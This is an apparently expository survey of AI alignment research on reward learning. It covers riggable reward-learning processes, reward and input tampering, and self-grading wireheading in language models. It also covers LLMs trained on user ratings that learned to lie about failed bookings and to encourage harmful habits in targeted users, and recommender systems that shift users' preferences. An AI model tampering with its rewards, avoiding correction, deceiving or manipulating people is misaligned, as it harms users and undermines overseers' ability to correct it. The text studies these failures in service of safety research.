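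In four small tests with simulated evaluators, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method given the evaluators' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues also prove that when the comparisons determine the return function, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned returns. A wrong model of the person is therefore not always disastrous. But designers would have to know what evaluators believe about the parts of the system they can't see, and Lang and colleagues note that people rarely form beliefs about the whole state of a complex system.

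One proposal is to let evaluators question the system about what they can't see, although nobody yet knows how to ensure that it answers truthfully. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose have studied another option, combining many cheap evaluations based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information.

Later work shows that the difficulty also arises outside learning from comparisons. Scott Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant in an assistance game can have an incentive to interfere with what the person observes. Garber and colleagues found a similar incentive when a person decides only from their own observations and ignores what they could learn from the assistant's request for approval. Giving such a person more information can lower the expected reward, so an assistant that controlled what they saw might do better by showing them less.

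## A child asking its parents for career advice: when the agent can steer what it learns

The robots in the previous section could misread a person's goal, but their actions did not determine what that goal was. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents whose actions can help to decide which goal they learn. In its main example, a child asks either its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever career that parent recommends. The child gets a reward of 10 if it ends up with the goal of being a banker and 1 if it ends up with the goal of being a doctor, because banking is assumed to be the easier career to succeed in.

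A history here consists of one question and one answer. A reward-learning process, written $\rho$, is a rule that gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ once the history $h$ is complete. For the child, the banker reward function $R_B$ has probability 1 after any history in which a parent says "banker", and the doctor reward function $R_D$ has probability 1 otherwise. The child then chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value,

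$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h).$$

This formula scores each history by the reward function the agent will have learned by the end of it. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed agents of this kind and called them value learners. A value learner can start without knowing its utility function, as long as its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function.

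The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why such an agent needs to look ahead to its later reward function. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose the right destination is worth 1 and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. The drone's current reward function gives 0.5 to each destination, so checking first is worth only 0.4, less than delivering without checking. Checking first is worth 0.9 under the reward function the drone will have afterward.

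An agent that looks ahead also has a reason to prefer evidence that leads to an easier goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had already examined when this problem arises for agents that learn their values while they develop, as children do.

### Three beliefs about the parents

Whether the child can steer its learning depends on what it believes the parents will say. Write $\mu$ for the environment, which here is the pair of answers that the mother and father would give. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, so that

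$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu,\eta)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about the environment.

A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R ,$$

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. As in the tiger problem, an average of reward functions is itself a reward function. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's policy can't change how likely each environment is. The converse can fail, as one of the child's three possible beliefs shows:

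| What the child believes | Expected reward function if it asks the mother | If it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely** | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
| **All four pairs of answers are equally likely** | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
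| **The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor"** | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared answer is a fact about the world, and the child can discover it by asking either of them.

If all four pairs are equally likely, asking either parent gives the same odds, so the child can't shift its expected goal by choosing whom to ask. But no fact about the environment determines the goal. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In this environment, a child that asks the mother becomes certain of $R_B$, while a child that asks the father becomes certain of $R_D$. $\eta$ would therefore have to assign both $R_B$ and $R_D$ to the same environment, which is impossible.

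In the last case, the child can predict both parents' answers. It asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1, so it has chosen its goal by choosing whom to ask.

### Learning about a fact

With an uninfluenceable process, the agent is a Bayesian learner discovering a fixed hidden fact, so the joint belief from the tiger problem also works here. The agent's actions may affect how quickly it learns the fact, but not the fact itself. Nor can it choose actions that it expects to push its estimate in a particular direction, because the average of its possible later estimates equals its present one.

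A riggable process breaks that last rule, and there is no fixed fact about the goal for a joint belief to represent. A modeller can still write the problem as a POMDP by recording which goal the agent has adopted so far. The usual algorithms will then find the policy with the highest $V(\pi)$, which may be one that steers the parents.

For each history, the inner sum in the formula for $V(\pi)$ is a number, so the process reduces to a single reward function over histories. *Value learners & wireheading* makes this observation about Dewey's agents. Armstrong and colleagues add that nobody can tell from this reward function whether the original process was riggable. A designer therefore has to examine how the agent learns its goal, not only whether it pursues the resulting function competently.

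### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in chess. After heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the coin lands, the agent can press a button that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

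Pressing the button changes which reward function goes with which side, but each reward function has probability one half either way, so the process is unriggable. However, an agent that presses the button gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning. Against an equally strong opponent, and ignoring draws, it would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Theorem 4 in the same paper gives a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

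For the child who thinks that all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the construction gives these reward functions:

| Mother's answer, father's answer | Reward function |
|---|---|
| **Banker, banker** | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ |
| **Banker, doctor** | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |
| **Doctor, banker** | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |
| **Doctor, doctor** | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ |

If the mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely and their reward functions average to $R_B$, as they should. If she says "doctor", the last two average to $R_D$. The same holds for the father's answers. Each environment now has its own reward function, so the child is formally learning a fact, although a parent would be unlikely to give advice that corresponds to $\frac{3}{2}R_B - \frac{1}{2}R_D$.

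The two processes have the same expected reward functions, so they also have the same optimal policies. For the chess agent, the theorem gives an uninfluenceable process under which pressing the button is still optimal. An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the agent is learning about some fact outside its control, but the designer still has to make sure it is the right fact.

### Accepting less under every goal

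Riggable processes allow a worse kind of failure. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". Suppose also that asking the mother subtracts 1 from the reward, whichever career the child adopts.

| | Reward under $R_B$ | Reward under $R_D$ | Goal the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask the mother** | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| **Ask the father** | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

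Asking the father gives 1 more reward than asking the mother under both reward functions. But the child scores asking the mother by $R_B$, which gives 9, and asking the father by $R_D$, which gives 1, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means that every outcome of the chosen policy is worse than every outcome of some alternative, under every candidate reward function.

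They prove that this never happens with an unriggable process. To see why, pick a benchmark between the two rewards in each column, say 9.5 for banker and 0.5 for doctor. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, either question leads to each goal half the time, so the average benchmark is 5 for both. Asking the father always earns 0.5 more than the benchmark and asking the mother 0.5 less, so their values are 5.5 and 4.5, and the child asks the father. In the riggable case, the average benchmark is 9.5 for one question and 0.5 for the other, so a question can beat its benchmark and still be the worse choice.

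A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. For example, subtracting 1 from the reward for each career whenever the child asks the mother is a relabelling. By Theorem 7, a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling leads the optimal agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. The proof starts with two actions that lead to different expected reward functions. It then uses a relabelling that makes the first action worth 1 less than the second under every candidate, but taking the first action leads the agent to learn a reward function that scores that action highly.

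An agent with a riggable learning process may therefore behave well with one set of rewards but fail after a seemingly harmless change, such as a small fee for one source of advice.

### Asking what a parent would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that works for any learning process and explain it with three instructions to an agent. The first, "Maximise the reward written in this envelope an hour ago", is uninfluenceable because the agent can't change what was written then. The second refers to what will be written in the envelope in an hour, so the agent can write its own reward. The third refers to what would have been written there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, which makes the process uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

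In general, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and lets each environment determine the goal that the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R\mid\mu,\eta)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

If the child's default is to ask the mother, then the mother's answer is the correct one, whoever the child actually asks.

Armstrong and colleagues compared agents with and without this repair in a grid of twelve squares. The squares next to the start hold a pile of money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and the father to the west. The mother is two squares east of the start. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under $R_B$, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under $R_D$, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, which until then is the average of $R_B$ and $R_D$.

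The agent's state combines one of twelve places with one of three beliefs about its goal (banker, doctor or even odds), which makes 36 states. The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Each setup had 1,000 separate training runs. In the table, the nominal value is what the standard agent maximises. The true value uses the mother's answer, because the repaired agent's default is to walk to her.

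| Prior over the answers | Standard agent's plan | Nominal value | True value | Value for the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mother "banker", father "doctor"** | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| **Both "doctor"** | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| **All four pairs equally likely** | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| **Both the same, either equally likely** | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

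In the first row, the standard agent can already predict what the mother will say, but its goal becomes $R_B$ only after she says it. It therefore takes four extra steps to ask a pointless question. Going straight to the money would have earned 0.4 more reward under either reward function, so this agent sacrifices reward with certainty even without an added penalty.

In the second row, the agent can again predict the answer, but this time it avoids asking. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would have a nominal value of 0.7, whereas taking the money without asking gives half of 10, minus the penalty for one step. An agent with a joint belief about a fixed goal would make neither mistake, because it would gain nothing from asking a question whose answer it already knew and would act on that answer without asking.

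In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it pursues the wrong goal and gets −0.3. When they agree, it averages 5.2, so its overall average is 2.45.

These values are easy to calculate by hand. The experiment also shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad plans, but not how often real systems face such choices. The comparison depends on taking the mother's answer as correct. If the default had been to ask the father, the same repair would have made his answer correct and been just as uninfluenceable.

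The repair also makes it harder for people to correct the goal later. Suppose someone watches the agent at work, notices a mistake in the instructions and puts a corrected note in the envelope. If they would never have noticed the mistake with the agent switched off, the envelope would not have contained the correction, so the agent ignores it. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify at run time is almost certain to be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

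### Reward tampering

Steering what one learns is a form of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning theory places the mechanism that provides rewards outside the agent's environment. In practice, a computer stores the rewards, and a sufficiently general agent may be able to reach that computer.

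*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The first includes tampering with the feedback people use to update the function, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as closely related to rigging.

Their example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the program that computes the reward mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also change each number itself by stepping on a particular square. What it does depends on which reward function it plans with:

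| The agent plans with | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| **Whatever reward function is in force at each step** | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| **Its current reward function, taking into account that a change would alter its later actions** | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| **Its current reward function, ignoring the effect of later changes** | Neither avoids the user nor changes the numbers, and ends up collecting diamonds |
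| **A Bayesian estimate of the intended reward function** | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| **The reward function the user would have set under a safe default policy** | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The last two agents have uninfluenceable learning processes, and they can prepare for a correction before it arrives. The agent in the third row has no reason to seek one out because, like the sandwich drone, it judges everything by its current reward function. But it will accept any change the user makes. The Bayesian agent may dismiss a genuine correction if its model of the user is wrong, and the counterfactual agent may dismiss one that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy.

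Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change, so it has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can switch to a process that outputs the current reward function. They prove these properties under assumptions that may not hold in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent would have a reason to change its reward function if showing people a different one could win their cooperation.

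Tampering with the input feeds false information to an unchanged reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In an ordinary POMDP, the car would gain nothing from this, because the reward depends on where the car actually is. The incentive to tamper appears when a program has to compute the reward from observations.

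Bill Hibbard proposed solving this by computing the reward from the agent's belief state instead. A car that knows it has triggered the bug still believes that it is far from its destination. The approach works only if the program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes show whether the task is going well.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that when rewards are computed from observations, the optimal policy can be to manipulate the observation at every step. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action, always available, produces an observation with a reward of 1, and that honest work earns at most $r<1$ per step on average. Manipulating at every step then has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Working honestly for one step and then acting optimally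 has a return of at most $r+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is lower by $1-r$, so the optimal policy always manipulates, whatever the discount factor. This result depends heavily on the assumption that manipulation is available in every state and carries no penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar result for an action that rewires all later rewards.

### Language models trained on approval

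Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models learn to influence the people who rate them (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

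Williams and colleagues then made most users in the second setting give good ratings only to sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Two attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the retrained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such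 weather.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would reward such behaviour. It does show that a small minority could be enough for a model to learn it. Training reinforced whatever replies earned approval, so the model didn't need to work out how ratings arise or plan to influence them. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over longer ones was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm.

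Africa and Ting removed the user and let models grade their own answers. They trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters under three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the external score. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade.

On a summarisation task, Llama-3.1-8B gave itself grades of about 0.95 when those grades determined its reward, while its external score stayed around 0.05. A model trained on the external score alone reached about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded external scores by about 0.92 when they counted as the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Much of the gap was therefore overconfidence that didn't depend on controlling the reward. The gap was much smaller when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clearer.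 On arithmetic, the other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades but still got about three quarters of the answers right.

The models in these experiments could influence only their ratings or grades. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) considers agents that can also edit the software that runs and tests them. Later versions inherit those edits, so tampering in one round can distort the evaluation of every round after it.

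## Bob and the conspiracy content: when the goal changes and the agent can change it

The child in the previous section could steer how it learned its own goal. An assistant can also change the goals of the person it works for, without falsifying any evidence about those goals. People's goals change for other reasons too, and a POMDP can handle those changes if the modeller knows how likely they are.

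### Drift that the agent cannot affect

Suppose the office that buys coffee wants either light or dark roast and has a 10% chance of switching each week, whatever the agent does. The modeller can put this probability into the transition function, as with the tiger agent's changing client. The joint belief is still a sufficient statistic if the reward for each order depends on the office's taste that week.

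But information about the goal now goes out of date. If the agent's probability for light roast is $q$, a week without evidence changes it to $0.9q+0.1(1-q)$, which moves it a fifth of the way back to one half. An agent that asks and gets a reliable answer knows the right roast that week, but its confidence falls to 0.9 after one week and 0.82 after two.

Suppose the right roast is worth 10 and the wrong one −5, asking subtracts 3, and the agent gets no other feedback. If it asks every $n$ weeks, its average weekly reward is

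$$2.5+\frac{37.5\,(1-0.8^n)-3}{n}.$$

This is 7.0 if the agent asks every week, 7.75 if it asks every second week and 7.6 if it asks every third. So the agent should keep asking every second week for as long as it works for the office. If the office's taste were fixed, the agent would ask only once.

### Drift that nobody can predict

A modeller may have no idea how the rewards will change. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a store manager who knows how demand behaves but not how prices and storage costs will move. In their model, the agent knows the transition probabilities and sees the state. Each step $t$ has a new reward function $r_t$, possibly chosen by an adversary, with values between 0 and 1. The agent learns all of $r_t$ after acting but nothing about later reward functions.

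No policy does well against every possible sequence, so the aim becomes low regret. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best fixed policy in hindsight. One way to keep it low is to score every policy and favour those that have done well. But with 30 states and three actions, there are already $3^{30}$ policies to score, about 200 trillion.

Even-Dar and colleagues instead keep a separate set of weights over actions in each state. After each step, the algorithm raises the weights of actions that would have done well under $r_t$, counting both their immediate reward and their effect on later states. The weights change slowly, so the agent's recent behaviour is always close to its current policy. For any sequence of reward functions and any fixed policy, the agent's average reward over $T$ steps falls short of that policy's by at most

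$$4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{3\tau\log|A|}{T}}+\frac{4\tau}{T}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. The number of states does not appear in the bound. With $\tau=2$ and three actions, the shortfall is at most about 0.2 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.02 after a million. The middle term should probably be $3\tau\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$, because multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies the regret by the same constant. The first term is larger either way, so the correction would not change how quickly the regret shrinks.

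Some later algorithms don't need to know the transition probabilities. *Refined Analysis of FPL for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* lists two, one by Neu and colleagues and one by Rosenberg and Mansour. Even-dar, Kakade and Mansour showed in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004) that the problem becomes computationally hard if those probabilities also change over time. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) proves regret bounds for that case, but leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve them.

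Low regret is a modest goal because regret compares the agent only with the best fixed policy. If the office wants light roast for the first half of the year and dark for the second, the best fixed roast is wrong half the time, and an agent with zero regret may be too. The comparison also uses the same sequence of reward functions for both policies. That makes sense for storage costs, which would have changed in the same way whatever the manager ordered, but not for tastes that the agent has changed.

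### Bob's two sets of preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such changes with a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. A DR-MDP has states, actions, a set $\Theta$ of goal parameters, and a reward function $R_\theta$ for each $\theta$ in $\Theta$. Here $\theta$ stands for anything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate what happens, including moods and beliefs. The transition function $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ lets the agent's action affect the next goal parameter as well as the next state. Carroll and colleagues assume that the modeller knows all the reward functions and how they change, so any remaining difficulty does not come from ignorance of either.

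In the main example, an AI system can push conspiracy content to Bob or leave him alone. Bob initially dislikes such content. Pushing it makes him a conspiracy theorist who wants more, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state.

| | Push | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural Bob's reward** | −100 | 10 |
| **Influenced Bob's reward** | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the undiscounted sum of Bob's rewards over $H$ steps, with each step judged by the preferences he has when the system acts. The first push scores −100 and every later one scores 100, so always pushing has a total of

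$$-100+100(H-1)=100H-200.$$

Leaving Bob alone for $H$ steps scores $10H$. Over two steps, pushing conspiracy content scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the scores are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him that way. In the infinite-horizon discounted version, this policy is best whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.55.

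Minimising regret doesn't help to choose between these policies, because each has zero regret when measured against the preferences it produces. If the system always pushes, Bob's preferences are the influenced ones from the second step on, and over a long run the best fixed policy for that sequence of preferences is to push. If the system never pushes, Bob keeps his natural preferences, and the best fixed policy is to leave him alone.

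### Which Bob should judge

Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the same $\theta$ judges every step, including steps at which the person has other preferences. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous. Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to lose interest.

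We can put $\theta$ into the state, as we did with the tiger agent's client. The pair $(s,\theta)$ follows a Markov process, so a planner can compute an optimal policy once it has a reward for each step. But someone still has to choose that reward when Bob's natural and influenced preferences disagree. If the system pushes when Bob is in his natural state, natural Bob gives that step −100 and influenced Bob gives it 100. The augmented state records the change in Bob's preferences but doesn't determine which number to use.

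Carroll and colleagues argue that using the preferences Bob has at the time of the action is a substantive choice, though it may look neutral. It leads to always pushing. The question of whose preferences to use did not arise when the tiger agent's client changed between rounds, because it seemed natural to judge each door by what the current client wanted. But natural Bob and influenced Bob are the same person, and each has a view about how the system should treat the other.

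Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule $U(\xi)$ for scoring a whole run $\xi$ turns the DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP if the state includes enough of the history. Computing the best policy is then a standard problem again, once someone has chosen the rule. Judging each step by Bob's current preferences requires only $s$ and $\theta$. Judging by his initial preferences requires the state to include those too, and judging by his final preferences requires a running total for every set of preferences he might end up with. The sufficiency theorem applies to each of these enlarged states, but it gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

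The model's rewards and transitions are not enough to settle the choice either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but after one she has more energy and wants the trainer to continue. Her rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the content system to leave Bob alone, which no rule based only on rewards and transitions can achieve.

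Adding rewards from different versions of a person also requires a common scale. The adviser who was unsure of a client's goal needed to compare the units of the possible goals but not their zero points. Here the zero points matter too, because the system's actions determine how many steps each reward function applies to. If we subtract 100 from both of influenced Bob's rewards, he still prefers a push by the same margin. But always pushing now gives a total reward of −100 over any horizon, so the system should leave him alone.

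Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system pushes a person even though the person's natural and influenced selves would both rather be left alone. Leaving the person alone is worth 5 to the natural self and 25 to the influenced self, while a push is worth 0 and 20, respectively. Over three steps, leaving the person alone totals 15, while pushing twice and then stopping totals $0+20+25=45$. The system pushes only because the influenced self gives higher numbers to both options.

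### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing, and expectations are left out of the formulas.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What it does to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Always pushes if $H>2$ | Favours changing people into versions that give higher scores |
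| **Final reward** | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Always pushes, even if $H=1$ | Gives no weight to what the person wanted before the change |
| **Initial reward** | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Leaves natural Bob alone; always pushes if he starts out influenced | Locks in early preferences, and can still change the person |
| **Natural shifts reward** | $\sum_t\sum_\theta \Pr(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_0)\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for improving on the preferences the person would have had anyway |
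| **Constrained real-time reward** | Real-time reward, using only policies under which preferences develop as they would under $\pi_0$ | Leaves him alone | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| **Myopic reward** | $R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, one step at a time | Leaves natural Bob alone; keeps pushing to influenced Bob | Plans poorly, and can still change the person |
| **Privileged reward** | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Someone must decide which preferences are the right ones |
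| **ParetoUD** | A Pareto-efficient policy among those that every $\theta$ rates at least as highly as $\pi_0$ | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except $\pi_0$ |

Several of these objectives resemble the way developers already train AI systems. A recommender system that learns from clicks approximately maximises real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. A developer who first learns a user's reward function and then optimises it over a long interaction is using initial reward. Training language models on people's ratings is closest to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches rest on simplifying assumptions, such as the system being able to tell the user's preferences from the state.

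A system that optimizes Bob's initial reward function can still have a reason to influence him, even though changing his preferences doesn't change the function used to score it. If the developer learned that function while Bob was a conspiracy theorist, the system will push him back toward conspiracy content whenever he starts to lose interest. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because once the system has influenced Bob, he will ask for more of the same content.

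Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (short for "unambiguous desirability"), allows the system to change people when every version of them would approve. In their example, Taylor can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they and the present Taylor all prefer either career to remaining stuck, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either one. It needs no common scale, because it compares each reward function only with itself. In Bob's case, every push lowers natural Bob's score by 110, so only $\pi_0$ qualifies. Similarly, in Diana's case, only never nudging her qualifies.

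The condition extends a test for nudges that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2022. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. The influence on Bob would pass that test because he would approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew's stricter test requires the person to agree both before and after.

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on what counts as doing nothing. For a social media feed, researchers have used chronological posts, random posts or no platform at all as the baseline. Each would affect users' preferences differently, so the designer's choice of baseline determines which changes count as the system's influence.

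### The poet who gets what he wanted

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that serving someone's initial goal can turn them against it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

An assistant with the initial-reward objective encourages Derek because his present self values being a poet, regardless of how he later feels about it. The assistant keeps encouraging him once he is a poet, even though he then evaluates every step at −10. It has no incentive to make Derek dislike poetry, and his dislike is a side effect of the only way to achieve what he originally wanted. The natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

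The same thing can happen when the assistant changes the person's preferences directly. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Charlie's original reward function gives this a perfect score of 0, up from −1. His new one gives it −5, because he is now anxious and still misses his target.

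### Long and short horizons

Bob's system had no incentive to influence him when it planned only one or two steps ahead, so a designer might try to prevent influence by keeping the horizon short. Carroll and colleagues prove a result that supports part of this idea. Suppose the world is finite and deterministic, and a person has two possible sets of preferences, with one action that permanently switches them from the first to the second. Suppose also that the system can get a higher average reward per step after the switch than without it, where each step is judged by the preferences the person has at that step. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch.

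This is because the system can reach the switch in a fixed number of steps, so it loses at most a fixed amount on the way, while its gain keeps growing with the horizon. Bob's preferences can switch back, so this argument doesn't strictly cover his case, but the arithmetic is similar. Always pushing gains 90 per step over leaving him alone, after a one-off loss of 200.

A short horizon prevents influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harm. A system that considers only the next click will recommend clickbait, even though users then lose trust and click less. A longer horizon would take that loss into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a system that plans further ahead might also learn to make its users addicted.

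Sometimes influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one of their examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7, falling by 1 each step. Over five steps, influence earns 4 and doing nothing earns 5. Over six, influence earns 10 and doing nothing earns 6, and influence stays ahead through 15 steps. At 16 steps, influence earns 15 and doing nothing earns 16, and doing nothing is better from then on. A designer who tested the system only over three steps and over thirty would miss the incentive to influence the person.

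It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, each time picking the video predicted to lead to the most viewing time over the whole session. The developers regularly retrain the prediction model on data from the latest version of the system. Each round improves the policy using an estimate of its long-term results, which is a standard way to solve a sequential decision problem. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose.

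### Economists and philosophers on changing preferences

In 1955, Robert Strotz argued that people abandon plans, such as saving for retirement, because they discount the future in a way that makes their plans inconsistent. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by $1+d$ when it is $d$ days away. Today, a reward of 12 in eleven days is worth 1 to them and a reward of 10 in ten days is worth about 0.91, so they plan to wait for the 12. On the tenth day, the 10 is worth 10 and the 12 is worth 6, so they take the 10. Someone who discounts by a constant factor of 0.9 a day would prefer the 12 on both occasions. Strotz showed that only constant-factor discounting avoids such reversals. He advised people who discount in other ways either to bind themselves in advance or to choose only among plans they would carry out.

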